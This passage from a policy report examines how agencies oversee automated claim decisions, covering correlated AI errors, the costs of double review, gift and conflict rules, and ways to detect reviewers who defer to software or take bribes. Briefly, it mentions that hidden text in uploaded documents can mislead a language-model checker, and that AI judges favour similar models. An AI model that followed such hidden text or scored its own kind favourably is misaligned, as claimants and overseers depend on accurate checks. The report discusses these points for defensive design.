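The main difficulty is that AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, independent guesses would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from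 different developers. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that a model acting as judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it.

For a yes-or-no decision, the important figure is how often the second system is wrong when the first is wrong. If each is wrong on about 5% of claims and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of claims. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 2.5%, ten times as many. Newer models make fewer mistakes than those that Kim and Goel tested, so both figures should be lower now, but an agency can't assume that the second system repeats a smaller share of the first one's errors. It would have to measure that share on its own claims.

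An AI checker is also open to different attacks. A broker who discovers what kind of false claim gets past it can file that kind repeatedly, whereas two human reviewers might judge the same kind of claim differently. Text hidden in an uploaded document can mislead a language model. A briber may instead try to reach the person who controls the checker's settings.

The better use for a second AI system is probably to choose which cases need another human reviewer. It could read the original documents, without the first system's score, and send the case to a second reviewer if its answer differs from the first reviewer's. Its agreement with the first reviewer would not count as a second approval. The first reviewer should not see the AI's answer before deciding, or they will have one more recommendation to defer to.

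### What double review costs

Dallow's office handles 24,000 flagged claims a year at 12 minutes each. If a reviewer's time costs £30 an hour, a second review costs £6. The average claim is worth £5,000, but the most valuable tenth average £15,000 and account for 30% of the money.

Suppose also that the first reviewers make honest mistakes in 4% of claims, and that a separate second review catches half of them. The office draws the second reviewer at random. In the earlier model, corrupt reviewers sell 12 approvals a year under random assignment. If all 12 claims are false, they cost £60,000. An honest second reviewer stops half of these, but recognises only one in 100 as a sign of bribery. An exposed reviewer loses £250,000.

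| | All 24,000 claims | The 2,400 of highest value | 2,400 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost a year | £144,000 | £14,400 | £14,400 |
| Honest mistakes corrected | 480 | 48 | 48 |
| Losses from bribery avoided | £29,700 | £8,910 | £2,970 |
| Bribe at which selling an approval starts to pay | £2,500 | £2,500 for these claims, any bribe for the rest | £250 |

Double review of everything means hiring three more reviewers. It costs far more than it saves from bribery, so the agency would have to justify the expense by the 480 mistakes it corrects. Each correction costs about £238 after subtracting the bribery savings, which might be reasonable if many of the mistakes are wrongful refusals.

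Reviewing the most valuable claims gives the best direct return, at about £114 per correction. But a corrupt reviewer will learn where the cut-off is and sell approvals below it. Dallow's claim would also be below it. An office that defines high stakes by how much money it could lose will miss refusals that could lead to someone losing their home, so it should count those as high stakes too.

The random share seems to save little money directly, but it covers every kind of claim, and nobody can predict which claims will be checked. In the earlier example, applicants paid £200. A 10% sample would deter the reviewer because the expected loss on each sale is £250. A 5% sample would halve that loss to £125 and deter nobody. If applicants would pay £500, the office would need to check more than 20% of claims. These thresholds depend heavily on the guess that one in 100 bought claims would expose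 the scheme when checked. If only one in 1,000 did, even checking every claim would deter only bribes below £250.

A random sample also gives the office a fair estimate of how often two reviewers disagree, which the high-value claims can't provide. It would be better to pay in full for both the random sample and second reviews of the refusals that would do most harm. Together they would cost £28,800 a year, a little over half the cost of one extra reviewer. If the office instead split a tenth of the budget for full double review between them, the random sample would fall to 5%, which would no longer deter a £200 bribe.

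## Conduct codes and the disclosure of gifts and affiliations

Even when claims are assigned at random, a reviewer may be the applicant's cousin or have a brother who works for the firm that sold the software. Agencies try to manage such ties with conduct codes, which set out what officials may accept, what they must declare and when they must pass a case to someone else. Codes cost much less than second reviews, but most of their rules depend on officials reporting their own affairs truthfully.

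### What the codes require

A conduct code usually starts with general duties. British civil servants, for example, must act with integrity and must not use their position to further private interests. Thomas-Symonds (2026) told Parliament in *Civil Servants* that the government plans to refresh the code that contains these duties. General duties are too broad to settle many cases, so governments add more specific rules.

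In the United States, federal law bars executive-branch employees from accepting gifts of any value from people who want something from their agency, do business with it or are regulated by it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Receipt of Gifts by Federal Employees in the Executive Branch*. Ethics offices can make exceptions. Under the main one, as of August 2026, employees may accept unsolicited gifts other than cash worth up to $20 per occasion and $50 a year from one source, according to *Exceptions to the prohibition for acceptance of certain gifts* in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Everyone at a company counts as the same source, so four salespeople can't each use the full allowance, but the company could still buy a reviewer a $10 lunch five times a year.

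Britain has no central limit on the value of gifts civil servants may accept. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance on civil servants receiving hospitality* forbids accepting anything that "might reasonably be seen to compromise their personal judgement or integrity", and departments set the detailed rules. The Planning Inspectorate's *Acceptance of gifts, benefits and hospitality* advises its staff, who decide planning appeals, to refuse offers politely if in doubt.

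Australia's threshold for declaring gifts is A$100 before sales tax. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Circular 2026/03* (2026) extends the guidance from agency heads to all staff. Agencies must keep public registers and have until 31 January 2027 to comply. Officials must refuse any gift that could reasonably seem to affect their impartiality. But a reviewer who accepts a harmless-looking gift worth A$90 need not declare it unless the agency has set a lower threshold.

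In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, last updated in November 2024, requires officials of every grade to declare relevant interests before they start work, when they change jobs and whenever something new arises. These interests include shares, voluntary roles, past employers, and the interests of close friends and family. Officials must also declare all paid outside work, even if it seems irrelevant.

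The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, meaning the official takes no part in the decision. American law makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. A separate ethics rule covers other ties that would make a reasonable person doubt an employee's impartiality.

After leaving government, an American official may join a supplier but may never represent it before the government on a specific matter in which the official took a substantial part. While still in office, an official who wants to discuss a job with a company must first stop working on anything that affects it. In Britain, senior officials need permission for most outside jobs after they leave, while junior officials need it only in some circumstances, such as when they dealt with the new employer in their official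 work.

Sanctions range from a warning to dismissal, and to prosecution under the American conflict-of-interest law.

### Who declares, and who reads the declarations

These rules were mostly designed around senior officials and people who award contracts, which leaves reviewers in an uneven position.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Senior official | Confirms interests every year. The department's audit committee examines them. | Files a yearly report that the public can see. |
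| Junior reviewer | Declares interests as they arise, usually to a line manager. | Files a confidential yearly report with an ethics official, if the job qualifies. |
| Reviewer who works for a contractor | No single rule. It depends on the agency and the contract. | Mostly outside the ethics rules for employees. It depends on the contract. |
| Supplier's developer | As for a contractor's reviewer. | As for a contractor's reviewer. |

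In the United States, the confidential report is for staff who use significant judgement, without substantial supervision, on matters such as contracts, licences or federal benefits. It isn't always clear whether a reviewer's job qualifies, and an agency could reasonably decide that a closely supervised reviewer doesn't need to file one.

Some agencies apply their conflict of interest rules to contractors as well as employees. The Registers of Scotland's *Colleague conflict of interest policy*, for example, covers contingent workers. This matters where a contractor supplies reviewers, as one did for Britain's programme of Universal Credit reviews. Disclosure by developers matters even more, since they can change the rule for every case. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, asks computing professionals to be open about conflicts of interest, but an agency that wants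 to know about a developer's ties would do better to require disclosure in the contract.

Codes written for AI do little to fill these gaps. None of the laws and directives compared earlier requires people to declare their interests before they can review decisions. In its *AI Playbook* (2025), the British government asks departments to keep meaningful human control but leaves reviewers' private interests to the ordinary civil service rules. Procurement law is stricter. Since February 2025, British agencies must assess conflicts of interest before they invite bids for a contract. An official who helps choose a scoring system therefore gets more scrutiny than a reviewer whose overrides later help decide whether the agency keeps it.

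Even where officials must declare their interests, often nobody reviews the declarations. The National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024) surveyed 35 British public bodies and examined six of them closely. Of the 35, 91% required a yearly declaration from senior staff, but only 40% required one from everyone. Most did not track whether people complied. None of the six could show that it routinely checked whether declarations were complete, and only one checked that staff followed the precautions their managers had agreed. At one of the six, the Environment Agency, only 31% of line managers carried out the required review of their staff's declarations in 2023, though the figure rose to 76% after a push from management.

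The person who assigns the work may not know about the declarations either. Only nine of the 35 bodies made junior staff's declarations available to their direct teams. There are good privacy reasons for restricting access, but an assignment system can't keep a reviewer away from a relative's claim if the relationship is recorded only in a personnel file. The system needs at least a list of the people whose claims each reviewer shouldn't handle, without the reasons.

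### A reviewer whose brother joins the supplier

Suppose Ruth Dallow's housing agency has a smaller office with two reviewers, one of whom is Denise Orrell. In March, Orrell's brother takes a job as a developer at the firm that supplied the scoring model. Under the British rules, the following should happen.

1. Orrell tells her line manager straight away. Siblings count as close family. If she waited for a yearly form in January, the agency would spend ten months not knowing.
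2. The manager decides whether the interest is relevant. The supplier isn't a party to anyone's housing claim, so Orrell might think that the job has nothing to do with her work. But each time she overrides the model, she adds to the record of its errors, and the agency will consult that record when the contract comes up for renewal. She could help her brother's employer by accepting refusals that she ought to question.
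3. The manager decides what kind of conflict it is. An actual conflict must end. A potential or perceived one may continue with precautions.
4. The manager records the decision, has the work reassigned and later checks that Orrell has kept to it.

The third step gives the manager a lot of discretion. The Cabinet Office's declaration guidance counts a conflict as actual if an existing interest "could" impair an official's judgement, which seems to cover Orrell. It counts one as perceived if a reasonable person could think so, which also covers her. The National Audit Office found that public bodies used various definitions, and it saw no need to separate actual from perceived conflicts, but the manager's choice between the two terms may decide whether Orrell keeps reviewing claims.

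American rules could lead to a similar argument. In one official example, an employee of the Department of Agriculture is married to a programmer for one of the department's contractors. The employee may go to the contractor's annual retreat with the other families, but "may need to recuse" from duties affecting the contractor. The criminal law on conflicts of interest covers a spouse's salary but not a brother's, so Orrell's case would depend on whether a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality.

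Recusal could plausibly take two forms. In the narrow form, Orrell stops attending meetings with the supplier and has no say in the contract or in reports on the model, but continues to decide claims. In the full form, she stops reviewing claims that the model has flagged.

In a team of two, neither full nor narrow recusal works well. If the office gets 80 flagged claims a day, full recusal leaves Orrell's colleague with all of them and cuts the time for each from 12 minutes to six. It also ends random assignment, because everyone knows who will get each case, and makes a second review impossible. Narrow recusal avoids these problems but has Orrell producing half of the evidence on whether her brother's product works. In a team of 20, full recusal would cut the time per claim from 12 minutes to about 11 minutes and 24 seconds, and under narrow recusal she would supply only 5% of the evidence.

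The manager, who has to keep the queue moving, therefore has a strong reason to call the conflict perceived, agree to "closer monitoring" and hope nothing goes wrong. It would be better for two small offices to swap cases. Orrell could review claims that don't come from the model, while a reviewer in the other office takes her share of those that do. Somebody has to arrange the swap before it becomes urgent, and small offices should probably do so on the day they open, because one of two people will eventually know an applicant.

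### Small gifts

The best-known experiment on small gifts suggests that they change decisions, contrary to the assumption behind the $20 allowance. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) gave students in Munich the job of buying products for someone else. The experiment had 740 participants (American Economic Association, *You owe me*, 2017). The details below come from the earlier working paper, also titled *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012).

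In each round, a decision maker chose one of two sellers' products, which were simple lotteries, for a client. The decision maker got a fixed wage whatever the choice. When nobody could give gifts, decision makers picked the product that the client preferred 92% of the time. In the gift version, one seller could give up a token so that the decision maker received two. The decision maker couldn't refuse the gift, and couldn't expect more gifts because the computer re-matched everyone after each round.

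The token gifts still influenced decisions. When the giver's product was plainly inferior, almost half of the decision makers bought it, compared with under 10% when gifts were impossible. Decision makers knew what the gift was for and judged quite accurately how often they had served their clients' preferences, although they thought that gifts influenced other people more. The effect was weaker when they bought for themselves, which is worrying for public offices, where decision makers spend public money on other people's claims.

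When the seller with the better product could have given a gift but didn't, the share of decision makers who bought from that seller fell from over 90% to under 60%. A rule that permits small gifts may therefore put pressure on every supplier to give them, because a supplier who gives nothing looks mean. A complete ban removes that pressure. Schmidt told the association that gifts should be banned entirely "for certain domains", and deciding on claims seems a good candidate for such a ban.

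Limiting the size of gifts did not help. Decision makers favoured the giver in 68% of cases when the gift was small and in 50% when it was three times as large. The researchers explain that people expect a seller to make the larger gift, and so feel less grateful for it. This result casts doubt on the idea that a cap makes gifts harmless, but it does not justify allowing large ones. The experiment included nothing like an envelope of cash, and participants did not have to consider their careers or colleagues.

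Evidence from outside the laboratory comes mainly from medicine. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) covers nearly 280,000 American doctors and payments connected with four brand-name drugs. Meals made up 95% of the payments and were worth less than $20 on average, so a federal employee could have accepted many of them. Doctors who had received a single meal prescribed the promoted drug more than other doctors did. Their odds of choosing nebivolol, a blood-pressure drug, over similar drugs were 1.7 times as high. For a doctor who would otherwise have chosen it for 3.3% of such prescriptions, the study's average, that would mean about 5.5%.

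DeJong and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. A company has good reason to invite doctors who already like its drug. The timing adds to the doubt about cause, because the prescription data covered all of 2013 but the payment records began in August, so many prescriptions came before the recorded meals.

Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch?*, tried to separate the effect of payments on prescribing from companies' choice of which doctors to pay. They used restrictions on payments at some teaching hospitals, which affected how much companies spent on other doctors nearby. They found that payments changed prescribing, and that companies aimed them at the doctors who responded most. Penn LDI's *Why Your Doctor Shouldn't Accept That Sandwich* reports that, in an early version of the work, cardiologists who received meals from a company increased their prescribing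 of its statin by 73%.

Influence does not always do harm, however. In the 2018 version of *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues estimated that the payments had benefited patients in this market, because doctors had been prescribing too few of these drugs. It is hard to think of an equivalent benefit from buying lunch for the people who review housing claims. Banning such gifts would have almost no downside, apart from some awkwardness when grateful claimants offer small presents.

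### Telling the claimant

Disclosure can go to the person affected, the public or a manager, and the evidence for one audience says little about the others.

Most of the experiments concern the person affected. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants guessed how much money was in jars of coins, with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Advisers who were paid when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who were paid when the guess was too high suggested about $20 if they kept this secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

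Cain and colleagues think that disclosure makes advisers feel morally licensed, because they have warned the listener, and gives them a reason to exaggerate, because they expect the listener to discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both mechanisms in further studies, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener, because everyone now knows what the adviser hopes to get. *Conflicts of Interest*, Ethical Systems' overview of the research, compares this to the pressure a beggar puts on passers-by.

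According to the same overview, later studies found that disclosure works better when listeners can punish a biased adviser, and perhaps when they have experience. It can also lead advisers to avoid conflicts so that they have nothing to disclose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used jars of coins but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

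Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are unconvinced by the favourable results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Real bias is often sincere, so a biased adviser may not seem to be lying.

All of this matters less to Dallow than what she can do with the information. She can't discount the reviewer's decision as she might a salesman's advice, and she can't take her claim to a competitor. If her letter said that the reviewer's brother works for the supplier, it would only alarm her, unless she also had a right to have someone else look at the case. That right would need limits too, or a broker could keep objecting to reviewers, just as he could keep refiling claims, until he reached one he had bribed.

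### Telling the public

Public registers work differently, because they can discourage people from accepting a gift at all. Most of the evidence comes from American registers of payments to doctors, and it suggests that the effects are real but modest.

Massachusetts began requiring public disclosure in 2009. In *Regulating Conflicts of Interest through Public Disclosure and Social Image Incentives*, Chao and Larkin (2023) followed 5,312 doctors over four years and found that they prescribed fewer of the marketed drugs than similar doctors in other states. Massachusetts also restricted some gifts and meals in the same period, which may account for part of the change. Some doctors did not change their prescribing. The UCLA Anderson Review quotes the researchers' view that bans may be necessary to remove the conflicts completely.

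A national register followed, with its first data released in September 2014. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure, with neighbouring states where it was new. In the average neighbouring state, the number of doctors who took meals from four large drug companies fell by nearly 900 a year relative to each of those two states. Travel payments, which are rarer and larger, showed no significant change in the main analysis.

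The companies may also have adapted. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that, among orthopaedic surgeons, disclosure was associated with more payments, mostly for food and drink, but a lower median value. The Munich experiment suggests that a larger number of small gifts may not be much of an improvement.

Expanding the register in 2021 to cover nurse practitioners and similar staff hardly changed what they prescribed. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, found that the share of cheaper generic drugs in these staff's prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to doctors' prescriptions, or about two prescriptions in 1,000. They considered this too small to matter clinically. Generics already made up about 85% of these staff's prescriptions, which left little room for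 improvement.

Research on officials' own declarations mostly concerns politicians. *Disclosure by Politicians* (Simeon Djankov and colleagues, 2010) compared the rules for members of parliament in 175 countries. Countries that published the declarations had less corruption on average, while disclosure to parliament alone showed no such link. Publication may reduce corruption, or countries with honest governments and a free press may be more likely to publish. Either way, researchers can study published declarations. Raymond Fisman and colleagues used those of Indian parliamentary candidates and found in 2014 that winners' wealth grew three to five percentage points a year faster than that of runners-up.

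Few governments publish ordinary officials' declarations. Britain publishes senior officials' paid outside jobs. For example, the Crown Commercial Service's *SCS Declaration of Paid Outside Employment* for 2025/26 reports that none of the agency's senior officials had one. Singapore and Denmark do not routinely publish officials' declarations, according to the New Zealand Public Service Commission's *NAP5 Conflicts of interest transparency cross jurisdictional comparison*.

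That restraint is sensible for junior reviewers. Journalists are unlikely to read 100 reviewers' declarations, but a broker might, because a public list of who reviews claims, with their debts and relatives, would help him choose whom to bribe or threaten. An agency could instead publish totals, such as the number of declarations, recusals and refused gifts.

### Telling a manager

Disclosure to a manager is the most promising kind for reviewers because a manager, unlike a claimant or a newspaper reader, can give the case to somebody else before any harm is done. None of the experiments above tested this. In the Munich experiment, for instance, the client learned about the gift and the choice but couldn't replace the decision maker, and disclosure had no effect on behaviour. That result is a reason to doubt the value of publishing information to people who can't act on it, but it is weak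 evidence about disclosure to a manager who can.

The main reason for doubt is how managers behave in practice. The National Audit Office describes a precaution against one conflict of interest that created another, which a second check might have prevented. It also describes a manager who misjudged the precautions badly enough to face disciplinary action. The declaration guidance recommends that a second colleague check the manager's decision. In Orrell's case, that colleague should come from outside the office and preferably not be responsible for its backlog.

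### Pledges and reminders

Agencies also hope that signing a code will make people more honest, and for some years a famous study seemed to support this. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people told the truth more often if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. The article included two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with customers reporting their mileage to a car insurer. Governments and companies took an interest because moving a signature costs nothing.

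In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues published six further experiments, including a large repeat of an original laboratory study, and found no benefit from signing first. The next year, a post on the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated data in the insurance experiment. One sign was that the mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000, which real drivers' mileages never are. The journal retracted the original article in September 2021.

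Another well-known experiment, from 2008, found that students cheated less on a test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. When 25 laboratories repeated it, the main analysis of 4,674 participants showed no such effect.

Some pledges do work, though. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 British and American participants in an online game about paying tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The wording mattered, and experts were poor at predicting which oaths would work best. Participants played the game minutes after taking the oath, whereas a reviewer may have signed a conduct code years earlier.

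The most relevant field experiment took place in Ghana, where Donna Harris and colleagues worked with the police. A random selection of traffic officers received training that appealed to their professional identity and their reasons for joining. Twenty months later, the trained officers had stricter views on misconduct and cheated less in a game with real money. The effect lasted surprisingly long, but officers may behave differently in a game than at the roadside, and nobody measured whether they took fewer bribes from drivers. Mulla had taken a course on bribery and still asked for money.

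### What a declaration cannot catch

No disclosure form would have revealed Mulla's scheme or Daugherty's, because a reviewer who takes cash won't report it. Checking a reviewer's declaration against company and property registers can reveal an undeclared business, but not a cash bribe. Some British bodies already search such registers when they award grants or contracts, and could do the same for reviewers in sensitive posts. Hidden income may also show up in what people spend. Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Klara Sabirianova Peter estimated in 2007 that Ukrainian public employees earned 24% to 32% less than comparable private employees, yet their households consumed about as much. This pattern across thousands of households can't identify a corrupt official, since any one of them might have legitimate money from another source, such as a relative.

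Declarations also miss interests the reviewer doesn't know about, threats that a frightened reviewer has reason to hide, and future favours, such as an unspoken understanding about a job. They don't protect against pressure from an employer's savings target either, because the form goes to the employer.

A false declaration can still help investigators later. Proving bribery usually requires them to connect a payment with a decision, but to prove that Orrell concealed her brother's job, they need only his employment record, her form and evidence that she knew about the job. This makes it easier for the agency to dismiss a reviewer it suspects of something worse, if it is willing to. Of the 35 bodies in the British survey, one reported using sanctions in the previous year, for two cases of serious misconduct, and 13 had no central record of whether they had used any.

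## Detecting a reviewer who defers or does favours

A reviewer who takes bribes won't declare them, and one who has stopped opening the files is unlikely to admit it, but the agency's systems log the decisions of both. The simplest measure from this log is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer accepted the software's output.

### What an agreement rate means

The best-known agreement rate comes from VioGén, software that Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much police protection the woman gets. Officers reportedly keep the software's level in 95% of cases.

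The EDPS and Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, both credit this figure to an external audit. But the audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), quotes it from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, so the figure is at least 12 years old. Eticas, which investigates algorithms, never got the data it needed to measure the rate itself. Spain has since replaced the system with VioGén-2, which Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced from 30 June 2025.

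Eticas concludes from the 95% agreement rate that officers delegate their judgement to the system, and Sanz Gallardo concludes that human oversight has become a formality. That may be true, but the rate alone can't show it. Suppose some software gets 5% of its cases wrong. A good reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs will agree with the software in about 95% of cases. So will a bad reviewer who never opens a file and overrides 5% of cases at random to appear diligent.

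| In 10,000 cases | Good reviewer | Bad reviewer | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 495 | 500 | 0 |
| Errors caught, out of 500 | 400 | 25 | 0 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 95 | 475 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 195 | 950 | 500 |

Both reviewers agree with the software about 95% of the time, but the good one removes more than half of the wrong decisions and the bad one nearly doubles them.

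An agreement rate is more informative if the agency knows how often the software is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI systems that write and test software, recommends comparing the reviewer's agreement rate with the software's error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with known errors "is not reviewing". That is a fair conclusion after thousands of cases, but if the software errs once in 1,000 cases, there is an 82% chance that a reviewer has seen no errors in the first 200.

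VioGén's error rate is hard to establish. Sanz Gallardo cites *New York Times* data showing that 55 of 247 women killed after a police assessment had been rated at low or negligible risk. These data cover only women who were killed, so they can't be used to work out how many of the millions of other ratings were wrong. Under the rules that Eticas examined, officers could raise a risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thought a level was too high had to leave it unchanged, and the log counted this as agreement.

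Changes in a reviewer's rate of agreement with the software can be more informative than its level. Eticas cites research from 2020 suggesting that officers relied more on VioGén's scores as the pandemic added to their workload. If the software and the cases stay the same and agreement rises with the size of the queue, deference is a likely reason. Agreement can also fall over time. According to a 2018 study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits.

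The worst use of an agreement rate is as a target, because if managers tell Ruth Dallow's reviewers that 98% is too high, the easiest response is to override a few more claims without reading them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends also reading individual cases. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly suggests judging the quality of overrides, but somebody has to know the right answer to do that.

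### Planting cases with known answers

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers notice errors is to deliberately include some in the decisions they review. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts such tests with checklists, which might cover only whether the reviewer has had training and whether the system has a stop button.

Airports have long tested their X-ray screeners this way. A program inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. The screener presses a button when they see a threat and learns immediately whether it was a test. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.

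Screeners who score well on planted images also tend to catch more real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted-image tests on 728 screeners at one European airport. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the real items. A screener whose planted-image score was one standard deviation above average would catch about 85%. But the planted images were easier, so someone who catches 90% of them probably misses more than 10% of real threats.

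An agency can expose a reviewer who barely checks by planting ten errors and failing anyone who finds five or fewer. About three in 100 reviewers who catch 80% of errors would fail through bad luck, compared with about 99 in 100 of those who catch 20%. The test is much worse at identifying mediocre reviewers, since one who catches 60% has only a 37% chance of failing.

Ranking reviewers takes far more tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate as a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, and reaching 0.8 took 214 tests on average. The number needed doubled over the four years, from 159 to 324, as average scores rose above 90% and left less room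 for screeners to differ. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images.

Some images are easy to recognise as tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of images, and 24% showed visible flaws. Reviewers could also recognise an invented benefit claim, for instance if its tax record had no history before this year.

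Planted cases may also help people find real errors, though perhaps only errors of the same kind. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search a screen of letters for rare targets, which people tend to miss because they are rare. Adding trials with planted targets reduced misses without increasing false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. An office that plants only late holiday payments may therefore make its reviewers better at spotting late holiday payments but not other errors.

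In Dallow's office, where each of three reviewers decides 8,000 claims a year, 214 planted claims would take each reviewer about 43 hours. In the office of 100, where each decides 240, the same number would nearly double each reviewer's work. Some of the planted claims should carry correct recommendations, or a reviewer who overrides everything will get a perfect score. The airport data had this gap because they did not include false alarms. The agency also has to make sure that no invented claimant receives money.

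Planted errors won't catch a bribed reviewer, who can correct them all because nobody has paid for a favour in those cases. To test for bribery, the agency would have to send someone posing as a broker to offer money. That raises legal questions about entrapment, and honest staff who found out might not forgive the agency.

### Checking a random sample again

The agency can also have someone else re-decide a random sample of real claims. If 1% of a reviewer's approvals are bought, a random sample of 50 of them has a 39% chance of containing at least one bought approval, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If only one approval in 1,000 is bought, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance, and the agency would need a sample of about 3,000 to reach 95%.

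The second checker must still recognise a bought approval. The earlier example of double review assumed that half of bought approvals look wrong to an honest colleague and that one in 100 looks like bribery. The sample of 300 then has a 78% chance of including a bought approval that looks wrong, but only a 3% chance of including one that looks like bribery. If reviewers also approve 4% of claims by honest mistake and the checker notices half of these, the agency will see about six honest mistakes and one or two bought approvals, with no obvious way to tell them apart.

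Deference is easier to detect this way, because a checker who opens Dallow's payslips will see that the first reviewer probably didn't. However, if the agency rechecks only overrides, it will never look at the work of a reviewer who accepts everything, and if it rechecks only refusals, it will miss approvals that people bought. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is uncertain. As with second reviews, the agency should still draw part of the sample from all decisions.

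### Patterns in the logs

Logs cover every case and cost little to search, but most of the patterns in them have innocent explanations.

Checking for unusual approval rates is the obvious test, but it can miss a reviewer who sells only a few approvals. Daugherty's rate stood out because he approved almost everything. Suppose that honest reviewers in the office of 100 approve 30% of their claims on average, or 72 out of 240. Chance alone will put most of them between 58 and 86, and about five outside that range. A reviewer who would otherwise approve 72 claims and sells 12 approvals will reach 84 at most, which is within the range. Approval rates are also comparable only if the agency assigns claims at random, because a specialist in difficult claims may have good reasons to refuse more of them.

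Time per case can show that a review was too short. If a reviewer closed Dallow's claim in 20 seconds, they can't have read the payslips. A long time proves very little, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Logging whether the reviewer opened the second tab would be more useful, although reviewers who know about the log can open the tab without reading it.

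Access logs, which record who opened or changed each file, are the best records for catching someone like Mulla, who searched outside his own caseload. But honest reviewers also have reasons to open files outside their caseloads. Suppose a rule flags 90% of reviewers who do favours and 5% of those who don't. If one reviewer in 100 does favours, then among 1,000 reviewers the rule will flag nine who do and about 50 who don't, so about 85% of the flags will be false. A flag therefore justifies little more than checking the reviewer's cases.

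Repeated pairings of a reviewer with a representative revealed the customs scheme in Madagascar. This method works well with three reviewers, because half of a busy broker's claims will almost never go to one of them by chance. It works less well with 100 reviewers. If 50 brokers each file 300 claims, there are 5,000 possible pairs, each expected to occur three times, and about 57 of them will occur eight or more times by chance. The agency should therefore look for pairs that are also unusual in some other way, such as the fast clearances in Madagascar. A broker can avoid the test by filing under several names.

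### When there are only two or three reviewers

Comparing approval rates fails in a small team, even though large caseloads make each rate very precise. Each of Dallow's reviewers decides 8,000 claims a year, so luck will rarely move a 30% approval rate by more than about one percentage point. A reviewer who sells 400 approvals could reach 35%, which is far too high to be luck.

The agency still can't tell what the gap means. With 100 reviewers, it would know how much honest people normally differ in strictness, but with three it sees only two rates of 30% and one of 35%. The third reviewer may be corrupt or generous, or may be the only one who opens the payslips. With two reviewers, the agency can't tell which is unusual. If all three defer to the software or work to the same savings target, their rates may be identical.

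A small office therefore needs to compare a reviewer with something other than colleagues. Planted cases have known answers, so they work even for a sole reviewer. The agency can also exchange a sample of claims with another office, or check whether a broker's success rate falls when a particular reviewer is on holiday. The reviewer's own past decisions are a weaker comparison, because someone who has always taken bribes will look consistent.

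### What monitoring does to honest staff

Monitoring meant to detect deference can also cause it, because a reviewer who expects to have to justify every unusual decision has good reason to avoid making any. Electronic surveillance seems to have had this effect in Poland's job centres.

How managers use the results matters. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners whose scores on planted images fall below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners by score. The EDPS warns against blaming individuals for failures that procedures and workloads made likely. If most of Dallow's reviewers miss a planted holiday payment, for example, the agency should probably move the payslips to the first screen before it disciplines anyone. It should also tell staff what it logs and that some claims are tests, and keep secret only which claims those are.

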